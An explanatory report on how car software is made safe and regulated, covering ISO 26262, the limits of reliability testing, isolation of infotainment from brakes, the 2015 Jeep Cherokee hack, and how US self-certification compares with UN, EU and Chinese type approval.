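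ZVEI reports that most contracts for automotive electronics explicitly demand compliance with ISO 26262, so a supplier that skips these checks usually breaks its contract, even though it breaks no law.

### Why testing alone cannot show that software is safe enough

ISO 26262 gives a numerical failure target for hardware but not for software. At ASIL D, random hardware failures should violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours of operation, a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. A company could in principle try to show by test driving that its lock software meets the hardware figure, but this would take too many hours of driving to be practical.

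If the software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of driving T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). After T hours with no failure, the company can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate that would make such a run less than 5 percent likely. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/T, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/T. Getting the bound down to 10⁻⁸ per hour takes 3 × 10⁸ hours, or about 34,000 years of one car driving day and night. If the software failed even once, the company would need more time.

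Software can have a failure rate even though every copy contains the same mistakes from the start. Butler and Finelli (1993) explain why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A program gives either the right or the wrong answer to a particular input, but inputs arrive unpredictably from the outside world, so wrong answers also come at unpredictable times. Working at NASA, they used an aviation target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, it would take about 1.1 million years to see one failure with one copy of the system running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

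They also considered whether a company could extrapolate from the bugs it finds and fixes. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Having separate teams write two versions of the program doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody can show by experiment that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

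Slow systems are an exception. If a program receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that testing would take about 16 months. But vehicle control software is fast. In Scania's trucks, a scheduler calls each application module every 10 milliseconds.

A large fleet can collect the hours, since a million cars driven for an hour a day reach 3 × 10⁸ hours in 300 days. But customers take the risk during that time, and the maker has to be sure of hearing about every failure. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts when the maker changes the software.

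In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that only relatively modest reliability can be claimed on scientific grounds. ISO 26262 grew out of IEC 61508, a general industrial safety standard that recommends statistical testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that even IEC 61508 recognizes how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

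### Is following the process proof of safety?

ISO 26262 relies on how people develop the software. According to Salay and Czarnecki, it assumes that enough rigor in development will reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

Critics can fairly object that nobody has shown how much safety a given amount of rigor provides. A team can trace every requirement, obey every MISRA guideline, reach full MC/DC coverage and still build unsafe software if the requirements are wrong. For example, when a car slides on ice with all four wheels locked, its wheel sensors send a valid message reporting a speed of zero. If the driver panics and switches off the ignition, software that passed every test could engage the steering lock while the car is moving, because whoever wrote the requirements assumed that stationary wheels mean a stationary car. Van Eikema Hommes writes that software "can only be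 as good as what the requirements have specified". The review also repeats Nancy Leveson's warning that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

ZVEI accepts much of this. Its guideline treats full compliance as the minimum for meeting the state of the art in functional safety, and warns that compliance generally isn't enough to make a product safe. The argument for the process is that testing can't provide the proof, so something else has to, and that each method targets a mistake people really make, such as typing "or" for "and". The standard also doesn't depend on perfect code. Salay and Czarnecki group its methods into those that prevent faults, those that find them and those that keep the remaining faults from causing failures. The check on the speed message belongs to the last group, and it works whether the corruption comes from a bug, a damaged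 wire or a programmer on another team.

That is a good reason to do the work, but a weaker reason to believe that the resulting software is as reliable as ASIL D hardware. Neither ISO 26262 nor ZVEI's guideline gives a figure for how much rarer dangerous faults are in software developed this way. Without one, "ASIL D" is a better description of how people built the software than of how often it will fail.

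### When no line of code is wrong

The steps so far assume that people wrote the program and can say what it should do. Camera systems that recognize pedestrians usually rely on a neural network, whose behavior comes from millions of numbers adjusted during training on example images. Even if the code that runs the network has no errors and follows every MISRA guideline, the car may still fail to recognize a person pushing a bicycle, and developers won't find a faulty line of code to fix.

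Salay and Czarnecki see two main obstacles to using ISO 26262 for neural networks. First, nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. Training images can't replace one, because they may contain few of the rare situations that matter most for safety, and the world may change after engineers collect them. Second, engineers can't read a neural network as they read code, so a review by a colleague reveals little.

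One estimate of how much neural networks weaken the checks in Part 6 of ISO 26262 weights each verification and testing method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, only about half of the methods still work, even if engineers can read the program. With a specification but a program that nobody can read, about a quarter of the verification methods still work, though nearly all the testing methods do. Code coverage also becomes much less informative, because a typical neural network carries out much the same calculations on every image, so one photograph can run nearly all of its code.

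Proposals for using machine learning in safety-critical code include first asking whether it is necessary. If it is, developers should specify as much as they can, for example by ruling out pedestrians five meters tall. They should also write requirements for the training data and check whether the network passes a test for the right reason.

The ISO 21448 standard covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or spray from a truck, that make a system behave dangerously while it works as designed. They can address the dangerous situations they know about by improving the sensors or software, limiting where the function operates, or handing control back to the driver in good time. They then use simulation, test tracks and long drives on public roads to search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of. Before release, the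 maker must show that the remaining risk is below a limit it has set and justified, and it must keep watching for new problems after the car is on sale.

The 3/T rule is more useful here because the limits can be less extreme. Suppose a maker decides that automatic emergency braking may brake hard for no reason at most once in 100,000 hours, because most such events won't end in a crash. It then needs 300,000 hours of driving without a false braking. A hundred test cars driving eight hours a day would take about a year. That is expensive but possible, although a retrained network is in effect a new program, so the hours driven with the old one count for less.

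ISO 21448 mostly concerns the behavior of the vehicle. Salay and Czarnecki, discussing a 2018 draft, noted that it had no software development requirements like those in Part 6. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, goes into the learned component itself. It is a publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It requires developers to:

- derive safety requirements for the learned component from those of the vehicle
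- manage training and test data as carefully as code, with requirements for what the data must contain
- analyze the component's errors and add measures against them, such as a second sensor or a simpler program that checks the output
- build a documented argument that the remaining errors are acceptable, and monitor the component once it is in use

It sets no minimum accuracy, so the maker has to decide how many missed pedestrians are too many and defend the number.

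ISO is also revising ISO 26262. UL, a safety testing and certification company, expects the third edition in 2027 and says it will adapt Part 6 to machine learning (*What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262*, 2024). A vote on the draft of Part 8, which includes the rules on tools, opened on October 14, 2026, according to the catalogue of Serbia's national standards institute.

Learned software in the infotainment system needs none of this as long as its mistakes are harmless. If voice control plays the wrong song, the driver asks again. But if the maker later lets voice control switch off the headlights, a misheard word could leave the car dark on a country road. The engineers then have to rate that hazard before anyone decides how good the speech recognition must be.

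## What stops an infotainment fault from reaching the brakes?

A carmaker can tolerate bugs in the album-cover program only if their effects stay inside the infotainment system. If one could interfere with the brakes, the program's QM rating would be wrong. According to AUTOSAR, an industry partnership that standardizes the basic software in control units, ISO 26262 gives developers two options when software with different ratings runs in the same control unit. They can develop all of it to the highest rating present, or show that the less critical software cannot make the more critical software fail. Carmakers generally choose the second because building a music player with ASIL D methods would cost far too much.

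Engineers call the result freedom from interference. TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021) gives the standard's definition: one element is free from interference from another if no failure of the other can make it fail. Developers have to show that infotainment faults can't make the brakes fail, but not the reverse, because nobody gets hurt if a fault in the brake software silences the radio.

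### Memory, timing and messages

Programs on the same chip usually share its memory. If the program that displays album covers receives an unexpectedly large picture, it can write past the end of its own storage. The extra data may overwrite the wheel speed stored by the brake software, which will then use the wrong speed in its calculations even though its own code is correct.

Programs also share processor time. If the navigation software gets stuck in an endless loop while planning a route, a brake task that should run every 10 milliseconds may not run, even though its code and data are intact.

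The last route is messages, which can carry a fault even between separate computers. In many cars the driver can turn off stability control from a menu. If a bug made the screen resend an old "off" message during a later drive, the car could lose its protection against skidding without the driver knowing. The standard also lists lost, late and misaddressed messages as message faults, along with a faulty sender that blocks the network for other computers.

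### Separate units and filtered messages

The simplest barrier is to run the radio and the brakes on different control units. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026) calls this physical isolation. Physical isolation closes the memory and timing routes. For example, an endless loop in the radio cannot use up the brake unit's processor time. The message route stays open because the radio needs the car's speed to adjust its volume and the screen has to send the driver's settings to the brakes.

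Many cars therefore have a gateway, a control unit that connects the car's networks and passes on only the messages its designers have allowed. It can pass the car's speed to the radio and block a brake command from the radio. But the stability control setting is an allowed message, so a gateway that checks only message type would let the old copy through.

The receiving software needs its own checks, like the checksum and counter in the steering lock. AUTOSAR's scheme also gives each kind of message an identification number, which the sender includes when it calculates the checksum. A program that receives a message meant for another program uses a different number, so the checksum usually doesn't match. It can still match in the simplest version, which has 65,536 possible numbers but only 256 possible checksums, so about 256 numbers share each one. Engineers can avoid the overlap by using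 no more than 255 numbers, or choose a newer version with a much longer checksum.

Even a perfect checksum shows only that the message arrived as the screen sent it, not that the screen should have sent it. Designers have to limit the damage in other ways, for example by making the brake unit ignore an "off" message above a certain speed.

### Sharing a chip

When the programs share a chip, its circuits and operating system have to keep them separate. The operating system assigns each group of programs its own area of memory, called a partition. A circuit called a memory protection unit checks where a program tries to read or write. If the album-cover program tries to write outside its partition, the circuit blocks the attempt and alerts the operating system.

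AUTOSAR lists several gaps in this protection. Programs in the same partition can still overwrite each other, so engineers shouldn't put programs with different ratings together. Programs with "trusted" status may escape the checks altogether. On some chips the circuit monitors only its own processor core, not the other cores or the hardware that copies data without involving the processor. *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs* (2026) warns that such hardware can bypass the protection and put the whole chip at risk.

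The operating system gives each task a time limit, measures how long the task runs, and can stop it when the time is up, so stuck navigation software cannot take the processor time the brake task needs. The system can also limit how long a task holds a shared resource and how often the task starts.

A watchdog is a timer that resets the control unit unless the software keeps reporting that it is working. Developers put checkpoints in the brake code, and a supervising program checks that reports from them arrive often enough, on time and in the right order. The timing check measures the time between two checkpoints when the second report arrives, so it catches work that finishes late but misses work that never finishes. Developers therefore also need the check that reports arrive often enough.

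A reset also interrupts whatever the unit was doing. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out that the standard tacitly assumes a vehicle is safe once a faulty function switches off. That is reasonable for antilock braking in an ordinary car, where the brake pedal still works, but a self-driving car has to keep steering while its computer restarts.

A hypervisor is software that lets several operating systems run on one chip. An entertainment system such as Android can run beside a small certified system that draws the instruments, and if Android crashes, the hypervisor can restart it while the instruments keep working. With static partitioning, the hypervisor gives each system its own processor cores, memory and devices at startup, and each system keeps them. *Jiao* (2026), a paper on robots, reports that this kind of isolation made the timing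 of a control loop running about 1,000 times a second considerably more regular.

Separate cores still share some hardware. A video playing on one core can fill the cache, a small fast memory, or crowd the connection to main memory, so a brake task on another core has to wait. *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (Khelassi, 2026) describes such delays as hard to predict, which is a problem for engineers who must show that the task always finishes in time. *SP-IMPact* (2025) tests two remedies, reserving part of the cache for each system and capping each system's memory traffic.

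Chipmakers can also put a nearly separate computer on the same chip. Texas Instruments calls its version a safety island. It has its own voltage supply, clock and reset, and can keep running safety functions if the rest of the chip crashes.

### ASIL decomposition depends on independence

Separation also matters when engineers want to use two lower-rated parts for a job that requires a high rating. In the ASIL D steering lock, one part could keep the lock from engaging unless the wheel speed is zero, and another could cut power to the lock unless the transmission is in park, so either part could prevent the accident alone.

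ISO 26262 lets engineers divide the requirement between them, which it calls ASIL decomposition. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists these splits:

- ASIL D becomes C and A, or B and B
- ASIL C becomes B and A
- ASIL B becomes A and A

If A counts as 1 and D as 4, the two new levels add up to the original one. The standard also allows one part to keep the original level while the other is QM, which counts as zero. Engineers use decomposition when a part is too complex or expensive to develop at the original level, or when its developers did not follow ISO 26262.

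The parts must be "sufficiently independent", a stricter condition than freedom from interference. Two parts that cannot disturb each other can still fail from a common cause, like the duplicated airbag circuits. If both lock checks relied on wheel speed, locked wheels on ice would make both give the wrong result, even on separate control units. A shared power supply or the same mistaken requirement could have a similar effect.

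*Quantifying Independence Redundancy in Systems* (2023) recommends using different types of processor and software from different manufacturers, but notes that independent components don't guarantee independent processing paths. Experiments can't establish that independence either, as Butler and Finelli found for separately written programs. Decomposition therefore relies on engineers finding every important shared cause of failure, because missing one leaves two ASIL B parts doing a job that called for ASIL D.

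### The 2015 Jeep Cherokee case

In July 2015 a magazine described how researchers had remotely reached the controls of a Jeep Cherokee through its internet-connected radio. The researchers affected the brakes, steering, throttle and ignition, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016). Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram vehicles. Its mobile network provider blocked the remote access, and the company updated the radio software.

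The company had known of the weakness for 18 months. FCA US (2015) states in its chronology that an outside security test found it in January 2014 and that the supplier immediately began work on improvements. These went into new vehicles from July 2014, but owners of the 2013 and 2014 models got no update until July 2015. The company first planned to offer the update as a product improvement, but NHTSA asked for a safety recall. The company agreed but maintained that the weakness was not a legal defect. When NHTSA acknowledged a smaller companion recall, it replied that a similar statement had "no force or effect".

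By July 2017 the company had dealt with 98.6 percent of the vehicles in the main recall (1,397,612 of 1,416,832), according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

Nobody is known to have used the weakness against a driver. NHTSA reviewed 30 complaints and field reports, 26 of which came after the article, and confirmed no cases of hacking. Still, the researchers had shown that software whose defects are tolerated could give an attacker access to the car's most critical functions.

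The case also exposed a limit of freedom from interference in ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions but not attacks. A malfunction may need an unlikely coincidence to get past a barrier, but an attacker can create that coincidence on purpose. For example, a checksum that reliably catches accidental damage to a message is poor at catching a forgery. Carmakers therefore also need security engineering, which UN cybersecurity rules now require in many countries.

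### Where security flaws concentrate

The Jeep case might suggest that infotainment is the main weak point. Basu and Staron (2025), in *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, tested the wider pattern with seven years of records from the US National Vulnerability Database. They searched it for automotive terms, removed false matches by hand, and assigned 1,663 vulnerabilities from 2018 to September 2024 to eight parts of the automotive system. These are their yearly counts, added up:

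| Where the flaw was | 2018–2021 | 2022–Sept. 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and embedded software | 903 | 118 | 1,021 |
| Outside applications, such as charging or rental software | 64 | 168 | 232 |
| Carmakers' and suppliers' own tools | 58 | 97 | 155 |
| Telematics (remote data services) | 51 | 64 | 115 |
| Control units | 18 | 41 | 59 |
| Infotainment | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Communication links | 10 | 13 | 23 |
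| Sensors | 10 | 9 | 19 |

The yearly counts add up to 1,660, three fewer than the stated total. Chips and embedded software account for 62 percent of them, and infotainment for 2 percent. But outside applications have overtaken chips since 2022.

The infotainment figure is almost certainly too low. Basu and Staron's example of a chip flaw is a memory error in Qualcomm's automotive audio software, which a driver would consider part of the radio. Qualcomm chips also caused much of the chip category's 2019 peak of 334. A company that publishes its flaws systematically will look worse in such a count than one that discloses little.

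The database contains only reported flaws, and the search could miss those whose descriptions lacked the search terms. The study also doesn't show how many of the flaws could affect a car's movement. The average severity score was "high" in every year, but the score measures how serious a security flaw is, not how likely it is to cause a crash. The study is better evidence of where researchers and companies report flaws than of which part of a car is most dangerous.

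Its findings do support the concern about memory. Reading or writing beyond the proper area of memory was the most common kind of weakness over the period, and the album-cover program had the same flaw.

### One computer for the screen, the instruments and driver assistance

Carmakers are now putting more of this software on the same computers. *Infineon on the shift from domain-based to zonal architecture* (Richardson, 2026) describes a move away from giving each group of functions, such as entertainment, its own computer. In a zonal car, small controllers serve the devices near them, and a few powerful central computers do most of the processing.

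*Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025), a review of the research, finds that the usual advice is to group software of similar criticality on its own cores and to add hypervisors and message checks. Separation that once came from using two computers now depends on configuring one correctly. Separation also doesn't protect a safety function that the entertainment software performs itself, such as showing the rearview image.

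Linux is attractive for these computers because many developers already know it, but thousands of people wrote it without following ISO 26262. In May 2025 the software company Red Hat announced that the certification firm exida had certified its Linux for cars to ASIL B. The certificate covers the system as a "safety element out of context", a component that its maker develops before knowing which car it will go into. The carmaker has to meet the certificate's conditions and still make the safety case for the car.

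Red Hat's Linux system can run safety software up to ASIL B beside ordinary applications on a single kernel, the core of the operating system, without a hypervisor. Its data sheet limits safety-critical code to the certified functions and lists one chip, from Renesas, as within the safety scope. The company announced that infotainment "cannot compromise essential safety functions", but according to its technical overview, the certification for mixing the two kinds of software covers "selected requirements" of two parts of ISO 26262 (Red Hat, 2025).

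Elektrobit, a German supplier, uses a separate monitor running in a hypervisor to check what the Linux kernel does. Elektrobit's *EB corbos Linux for automotive* advertises the "first and only" Linux solution to comply with ASIL B, but a footnote bases the claim on a positive feasibility assessment by the testing company TÜV Nord, which is weaker evidence than a certificate. AEEmobility's *Elektrobit* reports that the hypervisor does have an ASIL B certificate, from TÜV SÜD. The Linux product has still moved beyond demonstrations. In March 2026 S&P Global reported that Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, would use it in Mobileye Drive, a self-driving system.

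ASIL B is not enough for a function that could brake a car at full force on a highway. A carmaker could use decomposition to give Linux an ASIL B share of an ASIL D task, but the other share would have to run where a Linux kernel failure could not affect it, such as on a safety island or a separate control unit.

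## Who checks a car's software before it is sold?

The certificates that Red Hat and Elektrobit advertise come from private firms, and no law required them. In the United States, no public authority has to check a car's software before sale. In Europe, China and many other places, an authority must approve the vehicle type first, but its examiners work mainly from documents and track tests and don't normally read code. Both systems treat automatic emergency braking very differently from a music app.

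### Self-certification in the United States

A company that wants to sell a car in the United States attaches a label declaring that the car meets all applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). The law forbids a company to certify a car if reasonable care would have shown that the declaration is false, so makers keep test results to show that they took that care. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some cars and has laboratories test them. It can also act against dangerous defects in technology that no standard covers.

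In *SAE Government/Industry Meeting*, a speech to engineers, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison explained that US law requires the agency's standards to be objective and practicable, with test procedures that others can repeat. This pushes the agency towards measuring what a car does on a track, because two laboratories can agree more easily on whether a car hit a dummy than on whether a hazard analysis was thorough.

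FMVSS 127, the standard for automatic emergency braking, requires a car to warn the driver and then brake by itself when it is about to hit a vehicle or a pedestrian (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). In one test, the car approaches a stationary dummy car at up to 80 km/h while the driver does nothing, and it must stop without touching the dummy. Laboratories run the pedestrian tests in daylight and in darkness. Carmakers asked for several attempts at each test, which some other programs allow, but NHTSA refused, so a car that passes four runs out of five doesn't comply.

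Two more tests check for braking without a reason. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate 2.4 meters wide and 25 millimeters thick, like those that cover trenches at roadworks. In the other, it drives between two parked dummy cars 4.5 meters apart. The system may add no more than 0.25 g of braking, roughly a quarter of a hard stop, to whatever the driver applies. Full braking for no reason on a highway is an ASIL D hazard, but the US standard tests for it only in these two scenarios. NHTSA concedes that they are "by no means comprehensive" and expects makers to deal with other scenarios.

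In 2023 NHTSA invited comments on whether, instead of meeting its tests for false braking, makers should keep documents showing that they had followed ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or similar standards to prevent it. ZF, a German supplier, and Volkswagen supported the idea. FCA replied that the agency didn't need to understand how a company had developed a product, only that the product met the minimum. Honda, Mitsubishi and the main carmakers' association also objected, while safety groups worried that paperwork would replace testing. NHTSA kept the tests and decided not to require the documents. It still thought that following process standards in good faith made dangerous products less likely, but it could already demand such documents when it questioned a maker's certification or investigated a defect. US officials may therefore read an ISO 26262 file, but usually only after something has gone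 wrong.

### The deadline for FMVSS 127

Most makers have until September 1, 2029 to comply, and small ones have until 2030. In April, Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that litigation and a regulatory freeze had left carmakers unsure whether the standard would take effect at all. In November, NHTSA proposed postponing the deadlines to September 2031 for most makers and September 2032 for small ones. The change is not final, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* suggests that it is. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and the current deadlines stand until the agency issues a final rule.

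NHTSA justifies the delay with preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. In 2024 the agency cited tests of six 2023 models as evidence that the technology was available. One of the six passed each test with a vehicle ahead at least once, but only two of five runs in the hardest one. Since a car has to pass every run, that evidence was weaker than the agency made it sound. It was still reasonable to expect makers to improve, because they had built those cars for much easier tests.

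Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the extra time unnecessary and hard to understand when the government was also speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which use automatic braking. Perez (2026) quotes this passage in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*.

In 2024 the agency expected the standard to save at least 362 lives a year. If that figure is for roads where every car complies, and sales are steady, the cars sold in one year would prevent about 362 deaths over their time on the road. Two years of cars that don't comply would then lead to roughly 700 more deaths, spread over more than a decade. The true figure would be lower if makers could not have met the 2029 deadline anyway, or if they improve their systems without being required to.

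Most new cars already have some form of automatic braking. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, reports that 20 makers have met a voluntary pledge to install automatic braking in nearly all vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds. But the pledge covers speeds only up to 40 km/h, and the great majority of deaths and injuries happen in faster crashes.

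No Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) covers music apps, so the carmaker decides how much to test one before putting it in the car. If the same program also displays the rearview image, the carmaker must certify that the image appears within two seconds of the start of a reversing maneuver, as FMVSS 111 requires.

### Type approval

Under type approval, the maker submits documents and a representative car to an approval authority. A technical service often examines them. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, defines a technical service as a body that an authority designates to carry out tests or assessments on its behalf. Technical services interpret the regulations from day to day, but the authority remains ultimately responsible. Other countries that apply the same UN regulation accept the approval, and the maker must then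 build its cars to match the approved type. The European Union's framework regulation (2024) applies this system to all new vehicles and their systems and components, and provides for checks on vehicles already on the market.

For brakes, the main text is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023). Its track tests measure things such as stopping performance. Annex 8 deals with complex electronic control systems, including any that brake the car automatically. It sets no performance targets of its own, but tells the maker what to disclose:

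- what the system does, what signals it receives and what it controls
- how its units connect to each other and to other systems in the car
- which versions of the hardware and software it contains
- the outline of the software's architecture, and the design methods and tools
- how the system stays safe when something fails, and how it warns the driver

The maker must also analyze how the system would behave after each fault that could affect control of the car. It keeps this analysis but must let the technical service inspect it.

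The examiners then check the system in normal operation, and the authority may have them simulate a failure in any unit. Suppose the maker's documents state that if a wheel speed sensor fails, antilock braking switches off, the ordinary brakes still work and a warning lamp lights up. An examiner can send the control unit the signals of a failed sensor and check whether all three happen. FMVSS 127's track tests don't include simulated failures, since laboratories run them on cars in working order.

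For software, the maker only has to explain the architecture in outline and be prepared to show "some evidence" of how it arrived at the system's logic. The annex doesn't require the maker to follow ISO 26262 or the examiners to read any code. But a company that follows ISO 26262 will already have most of the documents, which is a practical reason to follow it.

The steering regulation, R79, has a similar annex. *Consolidated Revisions and Amendments*, on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, summarizes a 2018 proposal that strengthened it. Examiners audit the methods the maker used to ensure safety, both for the general concept and for the finished system. At the concept stage, they must also consider how steering interacts with the car's other systems.

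A recent crash exposed a weakness in the braking annex when a failed tire led antilock braking to act unsafely. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 13-H* lists a newer version of the regulation, in force since June 2025, which makes clear that the assessment covers antilock braking. But that version doesn't spell out that makers must consider faults in other parts the brakes depend on, such as the tires. The United Kingdom proposed adding this, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13-H* (2026), and a UN working group approved an amended version in September 2026. The World Forum is due to vote on it in March 2027. GlobalAutoRegs notes that an earlier British draft went further by requiring technical services to assess the maker's explanation of its safety strategy and its plan for validating it. That requirement suggests that examiners could previously accept the maker's explanation without testing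 the reasoning behind it.

Type approval doesn't always mean a stricter test. Several carmakers asked NHTSA to adopt parts of UN Regulation No. 152, which covers automatic emergency braking in cars, but the agency refused because it thought this would lower safety.

| | FMVSS 127 | UN R152 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact in the tests | None | Some low-speed contact allowed |
| Repeat runs after a failure | None | Some allowed |
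| Switch that only turns off automatic braking | Prohibited | Allowed if it takes at least two deliberate actions and braking is on again at the next start |
| Tests for false braking | Steel plate; gap between parked cars | Gap between parked cars; curves and turns |

The EU has required automatic braking for vehicles ahead in all new cars since July 2024. Its requirement is weaker than the American one but took effect five years before the American deadline.

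The two systems differ more over self-driving cars. The United States has no standard for how well an automated system drives, so a vehicle that meets the other standards may go on public roads, and NHTSA steps in if it proves dangerous. The European Union has criteria for assessing whether the maker's safety concept covers the relevant traffic situations, hazards and risks, and for judging the maker's test results, including simulations. Morrison, in *National AV Safety Forum*, said that NHTSA was working on a minimum standard for automated driving, but that no government had yet written one objective enough to qualify as an FMVSS. An American regulator cannot simply adopt the European approach, because two competent examiners could reach different conclusions about the same safety concept.

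### Cybersecurity approval

UN Regulation No. 155 extends type approval to cars' protection against cyberattacks. The authority or its technical service first examines the company's cybersecurity management system, meaning its procedures for finding, assessing and responding to threats, including those that come through suppliers. The certificate for this system lasts at most three years. For each vehicle type, the maker must then assess the risks, protect the critical parts and be able to detect attacks. The examiners test a sample of these protections on a car, focusing on the highest risks. The maker must also report its monitoring results at least once a year. In the EU, the regulation has covered all new cars since July 2024.

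An annex lists threats that makers must consider, including entertainment apps from other companies that an attacker could use to reach the car's systems. Examiners might therefore ask how the carmaker checks that a music app is genuine and what an attacker could reach by taking it over, as the researchers did with the Jeep's radio in 2015. They have no reason to ask whether the app skips songs or crashes when the driver opens a long playlist.

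R155 works by assessing risks and sampling, so approval doesn't mean that anyone has searched all the software for security flaws.

### Software that no vehicle regulation names

Vehicle regulations mostly cover specific functions, such as braking, steering, lighting and rear visibility. If a program performs none of them, nobody outside the company has to check how well it works. This applies to software for playlists, games, seat massage, restaurant searches and driving scores.

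Different standards for safety and entertainment software are harder to apply when one computer runs both, because a change to shared graphics code could affect the rearview image as well as the games. Examiners need to know which software, and which version of it, performs an approved function. GlobalAutoRegs lists a May 2026 proposal to add provisions on software identification and updates to 13 UN regulations, including those on braking, steering and cybersecurity. The maker would also have to give information on the system's software to technical services. Another regulation, R156, covers how makers manage updates.

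### General EU laws and the voice assistant

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for nearly everything that contains software and can connect to a network, from baby monitors to operating systems. But it excludes products that fall under the EU's General Safety Regulation for vehicles, because R155 and type approval already deal with their security. For the products it covers, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting since September 2026, and most other duties begin in December 2027.

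A music app that the carmaker installs at the factory is part of the car and therefore outside the Act. A phone app that unlocks the doors is probably inside it, because nobody approves the app as part of the vehicle. It is less clear whether the Act covers a music app that the driver downloads to the dashboard from an app store. That app runs in an approved car, but another company made it and supplied it separately, which is an argument for applying the Act.

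The AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that serves as a safety component in a product that already needs an outside assessment. A neural network that recognizes pedestrians for automatic braking fits this description, but EU lawmakers exempted vehicles from nearly all of these duties. The European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new vehicle rules. Until it does so, the braking network has to satisfy only the vehicle regulations. The 2026 amendment that postponed the high-risk duties therefore matters much less to carmakers than to makers of other products.

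The EU AI Act's special treatment of safety components doesn't cover a voice assistant that picks songs, so the Act's ordinary rules apply. The provider must make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious, and avoid practices the Act bans, such as harmful manipulation. EU data protection law also applies to recordings of what people say in the car.

Nobody has to check the in-car assistant's answers before the car goes on sale. If a driver asks whether a warning lamp means the car is unsafe to drive, and the assistant wrongly answers that the problem can wait until next month, the mistake could contribute to a crash. Neither the vehicle regulations nor the AI Act sets a minimum accuracy for that answer. The maker's hazard analysis might not cover such mistakes, because a wrong answer is not an obvious malfunction of any part of the car.

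If the maker lets the assistant switch off the headlights, the assistant could count as a safety component, because a mistake might endanger people. On a literal reading, most of the AI Act would then no longer apply directly to the assistant, including the duty to tell people that it is an AI, and the vehicle regulations would apply instead. This makes some sense, since vehicle examiners know more about headlights than AI regulators do. But no vehicle regulation yet requires a test of how well a car understands speech, so the riskier assistant could face fewer specific requirements than one that can't switch off the headlights.

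### China

China also approves vehicle types before sale, and the numbers of its mandatory national standards begin with GB. GB 44495-2024 on cybersecurity and GB 44496-2024 on software updates have applied to new vehicle types since January 2026, and from January 2028 they will also apply to types already approved. Like R155, the cybersecurity standard requires a management system and a risk assessment, but it also sets specific technical requirements with test methods, which leaves less to the examiner's judgment. For example, a car must check that authorized third-party apps are genuine and unaltered, and must keep unauthorized apps from directly accessing its system resources. For steering, GB 17675 contains functional safety requirements for electronic controls, much like the UN annexes. As under the UN rules, a music app's security is regulated, but how well it plays music is left to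 the maker.

### Is it better to check before sale?

The best argument for prior approval is that someone who didn't design the system can ask questions before anyone is hurt. Writing the documents may help even if the examiner finds no mistakes, because engineers sometimes notice a gap when they have to explain to a stranger what happens after each failure. But Van Eikema Hommes's doubts about independent assessors also apply here, and the maker usually pays the technical service and can choose which one to use.

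Prior approval can fail badly, as the Volkswagen diesel scandal showed. For years the company sold cars whose software recognized an emissions test and reduced pollution mainly during the test. The cars had been approved in both Europe and the United States, which requires a government certificate before sale for emissions but not for safety. Researchers uncovered the deception by measuring exhaust on the road. An examiner who read and understood the engine code might have found it, but the approval process didn't require anyone to examine the code. After the scandal, the EU strengthened its checks on cars already on the market.

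This was deliberate cheating, and most software defects are honest mistakes. But honest companies also design their cars to pass the tests, and NHTSA has observed that makers design their systems to meet whatever thresholds it sets. This is a problem for both legal systems and a reason to test cars in conditions the maker could not prepare for.

Supporters of self-certification argue that it is faster, since a company can change a product without waiting for an authority, and that the government doesn't need experts on every new technology. But the standards themselves take a long time to write. Morrison put the average at seven years from research to a finished rule. The British amendment on antilock braking may go from first draft to final vote in about ten months. It is a small change to an existing text, so the comparison favors the UN, but it still suggests that prior approval need not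 make rules slower to change.

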